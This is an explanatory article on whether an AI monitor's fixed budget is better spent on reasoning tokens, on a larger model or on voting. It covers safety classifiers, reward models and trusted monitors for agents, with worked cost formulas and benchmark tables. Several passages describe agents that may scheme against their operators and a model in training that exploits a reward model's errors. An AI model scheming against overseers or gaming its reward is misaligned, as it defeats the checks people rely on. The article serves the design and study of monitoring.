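# Spending an AI monitor's budget on reasoning or on a larger model

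## What monitors do and how they are measured

An AI monitor is a model that checks what another AI model reads, writes or does. Companies run monitors over chatbot conversations to catch requests for dangerous help, and over software agents to stop commands that would destroy data. They also use monitors' judgments to train other models on which answers to prefer. Every check takes time and money. An operator with a fixed budget can spend it on a small model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or on a larger model that gives its verdict immediately.

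Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean up old branches" in a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a shell command to delete those that match a pattern. The user may have meant only the local copies, and nobody could undo the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like this, adapted from the company's log of incidents.

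Before a command runs, the operator can send it to a monitor. A small model might write three hundred words on what the command does and what the user asked for, and then block it. A model many times larger could read the same text and answer only "block". If the two checks cost the same, the operator wants to know which stops more bad commands without interfering with good ones.

### Three kinds of monitor

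A safety classifier reads a user's message, a model's reply, or both, and labels the text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. The classifiers trained in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) give each exchange three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied or refused, and whether the reply is harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two ways to build such a classifier. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples, and the classifier infers the boundary from them without seeing the policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as input along with the content, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a conclusion. The operator decides what to do with flagged text, and often the user gets no answer. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning's Razor* that wrongly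 flagging 10% of harmless queries degrades a service for millions of people.

A trusted monitor watches an agent that might be working against its operators. The operators believe that the monitor is not working against them, and it is usually weaker than the agent. In *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the monitor receives the user's task and a transcript of the agent's actions and their results. It returns a suspicion score, and transcripts with high scores go to a human. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) first remove the agent's own reasoning from the transcript, because it may not reflect how the agent really decides. Their monitor writes some reasoning of its own and then a score from 1 to 10. Some monitors run before each action and can block it, while others review finished work.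 Because the monitor must be trusted, an operator may not be able to use the largest model on the market, which may be the same model as the agent or one that the operator trusts no more than the agent.

A reward model reads a prompt with one or more answers and scores or ranks the answers, often to train another model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative reward models, which write their judgment as text from which a program extracts the score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used generative reward models to train models that write stories. The model in training writes two stories for the same prompt, the reward model picks one, and the training step makes stories like the winner more likely. This process repeats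 with new stories. The reward model doesn't block any stories, but if it makes a mistake consistently, the model in training learns to exploit that mistake, and its scores rise while its stories get worse.

### Size, reasoning and voting

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to encode what the model learns. Monitors vary widely in size. Na's smallest classifiers have a few hundred million parameters, the reward models that Raychev and colleagues compared have between 0.6 and 14 billion, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard has about 120 billion.

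Models process text in tokens. An English token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model receives input tokens and generates output tokens. A direct verdict, which the monitor gives at once, needs very few output tokens. Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, averages about three in the measurements of *RealGuard* (2026). Reasoning tokens are the text a monitor writes for itself before its verdict. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, and customers pay for them as output but never see them.

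Many models let the developer choose how much reasoning they do. The same guide lists classification as a common use of the "none" setting, and security and code review as common uses of "xhigh", the most expensive setting. Checking a shell command arguably fits both groups of tasks.

A larger model costs more per token but can hold more knowledge. Reasoning adds tokens, which let a model take more steps with the knowledge it already has. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers to factual questions and sometimes made them worse. If a small monitor has never learned what an obscure command option does, longer reasoning will probably not help it much.

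Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Operators can increase it by letting the monitor reason for longer, with each step building on the last, or by voting, where the monitor judges the same case several times from scratch and a simple rule combines the verdicts. For block-or-allow verdicts, the usual rule is the majority. Liu and colleagues instead add up scores, so eight judgments on a scale of 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, which separates close cases more finely than a single judgment can.

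Two votes on a yes-or-no question don't help under majority rule, because they either agree or tie. Three or more help less than they would if their errors were independent, because verdicts from one model share its blind spots. With independent errors, three verdicts that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Raychev and colleagues saw only modest gains from taking the majority of 5 or 16 reasoned judgments. Sampling a direct verdict repeatedly only estimates the model's probability for each possible verdict, which a single pass already gives. A scalar reward model returns the same score every time, so voting over its scores adds nothing.

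Researchers have compared longer reasoning with voting at equal numbers of tokens, though mostly on tasks other than monitoring. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, ran five open models on three hard reasoning benchmarks, and chains that built on earlier attempts beat votes among independent attempts in 95.6% of configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long step-by-step tasks. Voting over direct answers from a 12-billion-parameter model helped slightly, but did worse than reasoning with the same number of tokens and worse than a larger model that answered directly. The same paper notes that voting has done much better on mathematics and common-sense questions. It therefore matters whether a result about "more test-time compute" comes from longer reasoning or from voting.

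Operators can also chain monitors into a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes the cases it flags to one that uses more. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code is an example. The first monitor can be an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal states the monitored model has already computed, so a probe needs no second language model to process the text.

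### Catch rates and false alarms

Imagine that an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful, and that a monitor sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless commands | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All commands | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The two rates have different denominators. Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, most of the flags in the table are false alarms, because harmless commands outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

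Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which here is (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8%. A program that passed every command would score 99.0% on the same commands and catch nothing. Google uses the same example in its teaching material for developers and advises against using accuracy as a metric whenever one class is rare.

Many papers on safety classifiers report F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right (80 of 278, or 29%). F1 is 0.42 for the monitor in the table and zero for the program that passes everything, so it at least ranks these two correctly. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. If the same monitor were tested on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless commands, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, its F1 would rise to 0.88 even though the monitor had not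 improved. A high F1 on a test set in which half the cases are harmful is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor will perform in a deployment where almost none are.

In real deployments, harmful actions can be much rarer than 1 in 100. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report figures from inside OpenAI, where a separate model reviews certain commands from the coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Some of the denied actions may have been harmless, and some of the approved ones harmful. A false-alarm rate of 1% on those 720 requests would alone produce about seven denials. If 10 commands in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor in the table would catch 8 of them and raise about 200 false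 alarms, so a human reviewer would open 26 cases for each harmful command found.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the verdict triggers. In Claude Code, it usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for another way to do the job. When people review the flags, false alarms take up their limited attention, and Storf and colleagues expect even a slightly imprecise monitor to overwhelm its human auditors. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that repeated false warnings can also make users less willing to respond to the next one.

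Most monitors produce a score and flag a case when its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and catches, so operators can trade one against the other. The score can be a number that the monitor writes down. Chegini and colleagues mainly use the probability that the model's next word is "Unsafe" rather than "Safe", computed either immediately or after the model has finished its reasoning.

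This makes it hard to compare monitors by their catch and false-alarm rates alone. If one monitor catches 80% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2% and another catches 90% at 6%, either could be better when both are set to the same false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore fix that rate and compare the catch rates. Ben-Levi and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of 620 harmless transcripts, or 31, and then count how many attacks score above it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the threshold would depend on only about three transcripts, so claims about very low false-alarm rates need large collections of harmless cases. The choice of measure can also change which monitor ranks higher. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold but lowered the catch rate at 1% false alarms.

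Another common measure, AUROC, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept.

Plain accuracy is a reasonably good measure for reward models that compare two answers. One answer in every pair is better, so there is no rare class and guessing scores 50%. The main problem is that the order of the answers can affect the result. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, found that reward models change their pick more often on harder problems when the two answers are swapped, which suggests that they are guessing. A careful operator tests each pair in both orders, which requires two judgments per pair.

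### Comparisons at equal cost

Many studies test whether reasoning improves a given monitor, but an operator with a budget also needs to know whether spending the same money on a larger model would improve monitoring more. For example, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) ran a judge with 4 billion parameters with and without reasoning. Reasoning added 10.5 percentage points of accuracy and multiplied the computation by 1.82. That is a good return, but the comparison doesn't show how well a larger model would have scored by giving direct verdicts with the same amount of computation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) likewise compares the gain from reasoning with the extra tokens it uses. It also reports that larger judges leave less room for improvement when they answer directly, which is a reason to test a larger model as the alternative.

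Other comparisons change several things at once. Na objects that earlier papers on reasoning classifiers compared a large reasoning model with smaller or older classifiers trained on different data, and credited the whole difference to reasoning. Na's own experiment keeps the model and data fixed and removes only the reasoning. This isolates the effect of reasoning but does not hold cost equal either, since the version that reasons costs far more to run.

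The price per token is a poor guide to cost, because a cheap model may write far more tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the dollar cost of every call, including the calls that choose among candidate answers. On mathematics problems, the low-priced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 87% at 17.6 cents per problem when it wrote three answers and picked one. Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% at 10.3 cents with one attempt. On programming problems, Flash was both cheaper and more accurate, solving 99% at 1.3 cents with one attempt, against 93% at 2.8 cents for Opus. These are not monitoring tasks, and a single attempt could itself include long reasoning, so neither result settles how a small reasoning monitor would compare with a large monitor that answers directly. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier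 studies had compared cheap models given extra computation with stronger models answering once, but only in narrow settings, and few had counted the cost of the calls that select or verify an answer.

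## What a fixed budget buys in tokens and parameters

A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A verdict therefore takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, counting both the monitor's input and its output. An operator can use this approximation to estimate how many more reasoning tokens a smaller model could write with the same amount of compute.

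### The exchange rate

Suppose a monitor must judge an input of T tokens. A large model with L parameters gives a direct verdict, which costs 2 × L × T, leaving aside the two or three tokens of the verdict itself. A small model with S parameters reads the same input and then writes R reasoning tokens, which costs 2 × S × (T + R). The costs are equal when

R = T × (L/S − 1)

If the small model has 8 billion parameters and the large one has 70 billion, L/S is 8.75, so the small model can write 7.75 reasoning tokens for every input token. That allows 15,500 reasoning tokens, or almost 12,000 words, for a 2,000-token agent transcript, and 775 tokens for a 100-token chat message.

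Input length matters this much because the large model uses more computation on every token it reads. The same formula gives the size of a direct monitor that uses as much computation as the reasoning monitor, S × (1 + R/T). If the 8-billion-parameter model writes 500 reasoning tokens, the same computation would run a direct monitor of only 10 billion parameters on the transcript, but one of 48 billion on the chat message.

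T includes any instructions and policy text that the monitor reads. A 100-token message judged under a 1,000-token policy counts as a 1,100-token input, which raises the small model's allowance to about 8,500 tokens.

Few verdicts would need anywhere near 15,500 reasoning tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model uses 500 on the transcript, it does one-seventh of the computation that the 70-billion-parameter model does for its direct verdict. By this measure, a small reasoning monitor saves a lot of computation on long inputs, but the measure leaves out several other demands on the budget, most of which come from reasoning.

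### What the approximation leaves out

These estimates omit attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with all the tokens before it. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) splits the computation per token into a fixed part, equal to twice the number of parameters, and an attention part that grows in proportion to the length of the text so far. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096, attention adds about 7% to the fixed part at 2,000 tokens of context and 57% at 17,500. Including attention for both models reduces the small model's allowance on the transcript from 15,500 reasoning tokens to about 12,400. The correction is negligible for the chat message.

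Memory traffic matters more. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed in the KV cache, and it must load them from memory each time it writes another token. *Block Transformer* (2024) explains that this makes writing slow because each step computes only one new token per request but needs the stored results for all the earlier ones. Requests served together can share each load of the parameters, but every request still needs its own cache loaded.

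Small models have large caches for their size. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters takes up 1.2 gigabytes and its cache for 32,000 tokens takes another 3.5, while the 32-billion version's cache for the same text takes only 8 gigabytes. Counting parameters alone, the researchers estimated that 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion model use the same budget as 24,000 from a 4-billion model. Once they added attention and memory traffic, the 4-billion model could generate only about 9,000 tokens on that budget. On competition mathematics, they found that a larger model was the better use of the budget up to about 14 billion parameters, and longer reasoning was better beyond that. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion.

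Those thresholds may not apply to monitors, because Sadhukhan and colleagues studied short problems with very long answers. Their formula also omits the computation for reading the prompt, which is nearly all the computation in a direct verdict. But for monitors too, reasoning tokens use more of the budget than 2 × parameters, especially on small models.

The approximation also fails for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so their computation depends on the active parameters. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model activates only about 5.1 billion of its 120 billion parameters per token, so it does less arithmetic per token than a dense 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model activates 3.6 billion of 21 billion. The larger model therefore has almost 6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and the smaller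 one can write only about 830 reasoning tokens on the 2,000-token transcript before it uses as much computation as a direct verdict from the larger. The operator still needs enough memory to hold all the parameters, which is a real expense for anyone running the model on a few of their own chips.

### Prices and cached input

Operators who rent models pay by the token, and output costs more than input. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both list output at five times the price of input. Memory traffic is probably part of the reason. At that ratio, if the two models' prices were proportional to their parameters, the small model's allowance would fall to a fifth, or 3,100 tokens on the transcript and 155 on the chat message.

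Actual prices are less favorable to the small model. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra also differ by a factor of four. Neither company lists parameter counts alongside its prices, but a buyer can substitute the price ratio for L/S. At a ratio of 4, the cheaper model can write 1,200 reasoning tokens on the transcript and 60 on the chat message.

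Caching further reduces the small model's reasoning allowance. A monitor that checks an agent after every action rereads the whole transcript each time, plus whatever was added since the last check. Providers can store the processed text and charge less to reuse it, often 10% of the normal input price. Both monitors get this discount, but the large one saves more because reading accounts for nearly all of its cost. The table gives the number of reasoning tokens the 8-billion-parameter model can write before it costs as much as a direct verdict from the 70-billion-parameter model.

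| Way of counting cost | 2,000-token transcript | 100-token message |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, 2 × parameters × tokens | 15,500 | 780 |
| Output priced at five times input | 3,100 | 155 |
| Same prices, all input cached at 10% | 310 | 16 |

The bottom row is a limiting case, since new text is never in the cache. With 1,900 transcript tokens cached and 100 new, the allowance is about 450 tokens. A small monitor that writes 500 reasoning tokens then costs slightly more than a direct verdict from the large one, though measured by computation alone it used a seventh as much.

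Caching discounts also vary by model. Anthropic charges 10% of the input price for cached text on Haiku 4.5 but 5% on Opus 5.5, so cached text costs only twice as much on Opus. On a fully cached 2,000-token transcript, choosing Haiku saves enough to buy about 40 reasoning tokens, or a sentence or two.

Some direct monitors use caching to give a verdict at every token. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a safety classifier that updates its score after each token of a chatbot's reply and can stop the reply midway. It stores its intermediate results, so it processes each token only once. This classifier and a second one for users' messages together added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. A reasoning monitor could not give a verdict at every token on a similar budget, because it would have to write a new argument each time.

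### Delay

Two monitors that cost the same can differ greatly in speed. A model reads its input in parallel but writes tokens one at a time. At 200 tokens per second, the 15,500 reasoning tokens in the top row of the table would take 78 seconds, which is too long to hold up a shell command. The 450 tokens in the partly cached case would take a little over two seconds.

Smaller models generate text faster, but the gain in speed is less than proportional to the reduction in size. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* estimates that generation speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. By that rule, an 8-billion-parameter model generates text about three times as fast as a 70-billion-parameter one. In the time the large model takes to generate a three-token verdict, the small one can generate about nine tokens, plus a few more because it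 finishes processing the input sooner.

Voting over several sampled answers takes less time than one long chain of reasoning because the samples can be generated in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

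Anthropic charges twice its standard price for a faster version of Opus 5.5 and half for batches of work that can wait. A monitor that reviews finished transcripts overnight can use the batch discount and reason at length, but one that must approve a command before it runs has no time for batching or long reasoning.

### What voting can fix

An operator could divide the 15,500 tokens into five reasoning chains of 3,100 and take the majority verdict, since the model can process the input once for all five. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are spread across cases.

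If errors are independent and each verdict is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time, compared with the 89.6% worked out earlier for three. If the monitor instead always errs on the same 15% of cases and is right 94% of the time on the rest, a single verdict is still right 80% of the time overall. Three votes then raise accuracy to 84.2% and five raise it to 84.8%, but no number of votes can raise it past 85%.

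An operator could tell these two monitors apart only by having each judge the same cases repeatedly, not by comparing their overall accuracy.

Voting does harm in the cases between those extremes that a monitor gets right sometimes but less than half the time. If the monitor flags a certain attack in 40% of samples, a majority of five samples will flag it only 32% of the time. The operator could instead block a command when any of the five samples flags it, which would raise the catch rate to 92%. But a harmless command with a 2% chance of being flagged in each sample would then set off a false alarm 9.6% of the time.

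*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that voting amplifies a model's most common answer, right or wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions. With 64 votes, accuracy fell on 57% of the questions for a 7-billion-parameter model and on 66% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because voting helped a lot on a few questions.

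Those questions had several answer options. Voting works less well for yes-or-no verdicts, because all the wrong votes are the same. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a pool of 20 answers in which 8 are correct. Voting succeeds 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, and 20.5% of the time if they are all the same. Many of voting's good results come from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's most common answer was correct on 45% of competition problems, although more than half of its answers were correct on only 20% of them. A monitor that chooses between block and allow needs more than half of its votes to be correct, so at the same rates it would be right on only 20% of cases.

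Bay and Yearick also analyzed a set of school mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 77% right with one sample, and voting over thousands of samples raised this to 87%. The 70-billion-parameter version got 93% right with one sample, which costs about as much as nine samples from the small model. Both models wrote out their working, so this compares size with voting rather than with reasoning, but the gap is large enough that voting on a small monitor looks like a poor use of money.

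Different models can make many of the same errors, so combining their votes may add little accuracy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. From the correlations between the models' errors, Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. People also disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels.

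### What reasoning tokens add

A monitor that gives a verdict directly, without reasoning first, can do only a fixed amount of sequential work. Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but a step that depends on the result of another needs a later layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable in a fixed number of highly parallel steps. TC⁰ includes counting and sorting, but complexity theorists believe it excludes some simple-sounding tasks, such as tracking the state of a machine through a long series of changes or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

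Reasoning removes the fixed limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so a later pass can start from an earlier result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the gain depends on how the number of reasoning tokens grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a system that moves between a limited number of states. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

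*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) linked the number of steps more directly to the amount of computation a transformer can do. Roughly, a transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any logic circuit with T gates. The researchers also trained small transformers on serial tasks, such as applying a long series of reorderings to a list. Shallow models did poorly when they answered at once and well when they could write intermediate steps.

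Some monitoring tasks are serial in this way. Suppose an agent stores a folder name in a variable at step 3, changes it at step 19, renames two folders at step 30, and at step 40 deletes whatever folder the variable now names. To judge the deletion, the monitor must track the variable and the folder names through each change. The theory suggests that a one-line rationale would help little, and that the useful length of reasoning grows with the number of changes to track.

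These theorems are limited evidence about monitors because they concern what some choice of parameters could compute on inputs of any length, and training may not find that choice. Real transcripts are finite, and a model with enough layers may handle every case that comes up. Larger models also usually have more layers. Llama 3 has 32 at 8 billion parameters and 80 at 70 billion. A larger model therefore adds some sequential computation, though far less than a thousand reasoning tokens do.

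### What parameters add

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how many facts a model can store. They trained models of different sizes on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text held and could test how much each model recalled. Capacity grew in proportion to size, at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 16 billion bits and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140 billion.

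Invented biographies are much cleaner than the web, so real models probably store less. The experiment still explains why small models lose rare facts first, since training repeats those facts least. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in real training data. Models answered a question more accurately when more of their training documents covered it. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that they would need to grow by orders of magnitude to answer questions about them well. Giving the model a relevant document also helped, and it took much less compute.

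Sparse models may avoid the trade-off. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models using under a tenth of their parameters on each token stored about three-quarters as much knowledge per parameter as dense ones. If that holds for models trained on ordinary text, a sparse monitor would have most of the knowledge of an equally large dense model but use only as much compute per token as a small one, leaving more compute for reasoning.

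Reasoning can't retrieve a fact the model didn't learn in training, which fits the earlier results on factual questions. But it can sometimes narrow down an answer from related facts, and so partly make up for knowledge that a smaller model lacks.

### Snell and colleagues, and what came later

The best-known early study of this trade-off, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024), compares two ways a developer could spend a larger total budget that covers both training and use. The developer could use a model about 14 times larger that answers each mathematics problem once, or keep the small model and give it more test-time compute to revise its own answers or search among candidates with the help of a reward model.

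The small model took less computation to train, so it could use more at inference. How much more depended on how heavily the developer would use the model. At 0.16 inference tokens per training token, the paper's formula gives the small model about 258 times its normal inference computation. At 22 inference tokens per training token, it gives only about 16 times. Extra inference computation generally worked better on easy and intermediate problems or under light use, while the larger model tended to do better on hard problems or under heavy use.

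An operator choosing between two existing monitors pays for training only through the price. That puts monitoring beyond the heavy-use end of the range that Snell and colleagues tested, where the smaller model's token allowance shrinks to 14 times the larger model's and the larger model had the advantage. For this choice, the paper's results therefore lean toward the larger model, although people often cite it as showing that small models with more thinking time beat large ones.

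Later work strengthened the case for small models in some ways and weakened it in others. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a 1-billion-parameter model could outscore a 405-billion-parameter one on a standard mathematics test. The small model relied on a separate reward model to score its steps, and the best method varied with the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. A monitor usually has nothing comparable to check its verdicts. Developers also began to train models to reason at length, which makes each reasoning token more useful than a token spent on the revisions used in 2024. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that 32-billion-parameter models that reasoned about each step of a solution were slightly better at finding errors than a 72-billion-parameter model that scored the steps directly. But counting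 memory traffic toward the budget, as Sadhukhan and colleagues did, makes small models with long reasoning look worse than they did in 2024.

### Which misses each kind of spending should repair

We can use the theory and the cost formula to predict which of a monitor's errors more reasoning should remove and which a larger model should, though experiments on monitors could contradict these predictions.

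Reasoning should fix misses where the monitor has all the facts it needs but must combine them step by step. Examples include the agent that deletes whatever folder its variable specifies and a policy whose exception has its own exception.

A larger model should catch what a smaller one misses because it lacks knowledge. For example, the colon in "git push origin :release" makes the command delete the "release" branch from the shared server. A monitor that never learned this convention will mistake the command for an ordinary upload, and five hundred words of reasoning won't correct the mistake. The same goes for an unfamiliar chemical name or slang term for a drug.

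Voting should help only when the verdict varies from sample to sample and most samples are right. None of the three will help when the input lacks the necessary information. The user who wanted old branches cleaned up never said which copies they meant, so a monitor of any size would have to guess or ask.

Input length and type of error often favor the same choice. Requests for dangerous chemistry tend to be short and to depend on specialized knowledge, both of which favor the larger model. Long agent transcripts full of common commands favor reasoning, though they may not if the monitor checks every step and caching makes rereading cheap.

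An operator can check the prediction on cases its monitor got wrong. If adding the relevant manual page to the input corrects the monitor's direct verdict, the monitor lacked knowledge, and supplying the page may use less of the budget than a larger model would. If twenty samples split fourteen to six in favor of the right verdict, voting will probably help. If the monitor is wrong every time even with all the facts in its input, longer reasoning is the remedy to try.

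## Reward models and verifiers on fixed test sets

Much of the evidence on reasoning versus size comes from reward models and verifiers, which are models that check whether an answer is correct. A typical test gives the model a question with two answers, one known to be better, and counts how often the model picks the better one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the judge that did better on fixed tests was not generally the better one for training another model, so these scores alone are not enough to choose a model for training.

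### From critiques to a score

Liu and colleagues built a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM. Given a question and some candidate answers, it writes a few principles, which are criteria suited to that question. It then uses these principles to write a critique of the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on judgments that had picked the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 when it didn't. Without the principles, average accuracy over four benchmark scores fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

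The model samples its words with some randomness, so it writes different principles and critiques each time. The researchers shuffled the answers before each sample and added up the scores. Some critiques are poor, so they also trained a second model to predict from a critique whether its verdict is right. They used its ratings to discard the lower-rated half of the critiques before adding up the remaining scores.

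With one sampled critique, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9%. Eight critiques raised this to 70.6% and 32 to 71.0%. With the filter, the averages were 72.0% for eight and 72.8% for 32, so filtering eight critiques worked better than adding up 32 unfiltered ones. But the same model averaged 69.9% with a single critique when it always chose the most likely next word, and 32 unfiltered samples improved on that by only 1.1 points.

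Voting helps only when the scores vary between samples. Liu and colleagues also tested a model that writes a critique but gives its score through a separate numerical output. Taking eight samples raised its average by only 0.3 points, because the scores barely changed even when the critiques did. In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that extra samples helped every type of video reward model except those that output only a number.

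DeepSeek-GRM can also judge a single answer, which is closer to what a monitor does. On a test of finding errors in single responses, its AUROC was 0.722 with one critique and 0.744 with eight.

### Thirty-two critiques or a larger model

Liu and colleagues also trained larger versions and compared them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety, and mathematics and code.

| DeepSeek-GRM version | Critiques per case | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
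|---|---|---|---|
| 16B | 1 | Yes | 82.9% |
| 27B | 1 | No | 84.5% |
| 27B | 1 | Yes | 86.0% |
| 236B | 1 | No | 85.3% |
| 671B | 1 | No | 88.4% |
| 27B | 32 | Yes | 88.5% |
| 27B with filter | 8 | Yes | 89.8% |
| 27B with filter | 32 | Yes | 90.4% |

The researchers concluded that extra samples could work better than extra parameters, but they did not compare the models at equal computation. The largest model has 671 billion parameters but is sparse, and uses only about 37 billion per token. By the formula 2 × parameters × tokens, writing 32 critiques with the 27-billion-parameter model took about as much computation as writing 23 critiques of the same length with the largest model, which wrote only one. Eight critiques with the filter took about 12 times as much computation as that single critique, because the filter is another 27-billion-parameter model and must read every critique.

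The models above 27 billion parameters also had less training. They were not trained with reinforcement learning, which had raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.5 points, and they were fine-tuned on only 50,000 sampled judgments. With full training, the largest model would probably have scored above 88.4%.

The 27-billion-parameter model still has practical advantages. It needs far less memory, and a server can generate its critiques in parallel. An operator who can't host the largest model can use voting to approach that model's accuracy, but voting doesn't save computation.

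### Reasoning and direct verdicts with the same training

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a better-controlled comparison because it trains reasoning judges and direct judges from the same base models and data. The reasoning judges read a question and two answers, write a long chain of reasoning and then name the better answer. The researchers started from open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that could already reason, and trained these judges by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 answer pairs, rewarding only the correct choice. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

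| Judge | Overall | Mathematics and code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 80.2% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| 7B, reasoning | 82.2% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| 7B, reasoning, 16 votes | 84.8% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| 32B, direct | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| 32B, reasoning | 91.2% | 98.3% | 90.7% |
| 32B, reasoning, 16 votes | 91.9% | 98.6% | 91.6% |

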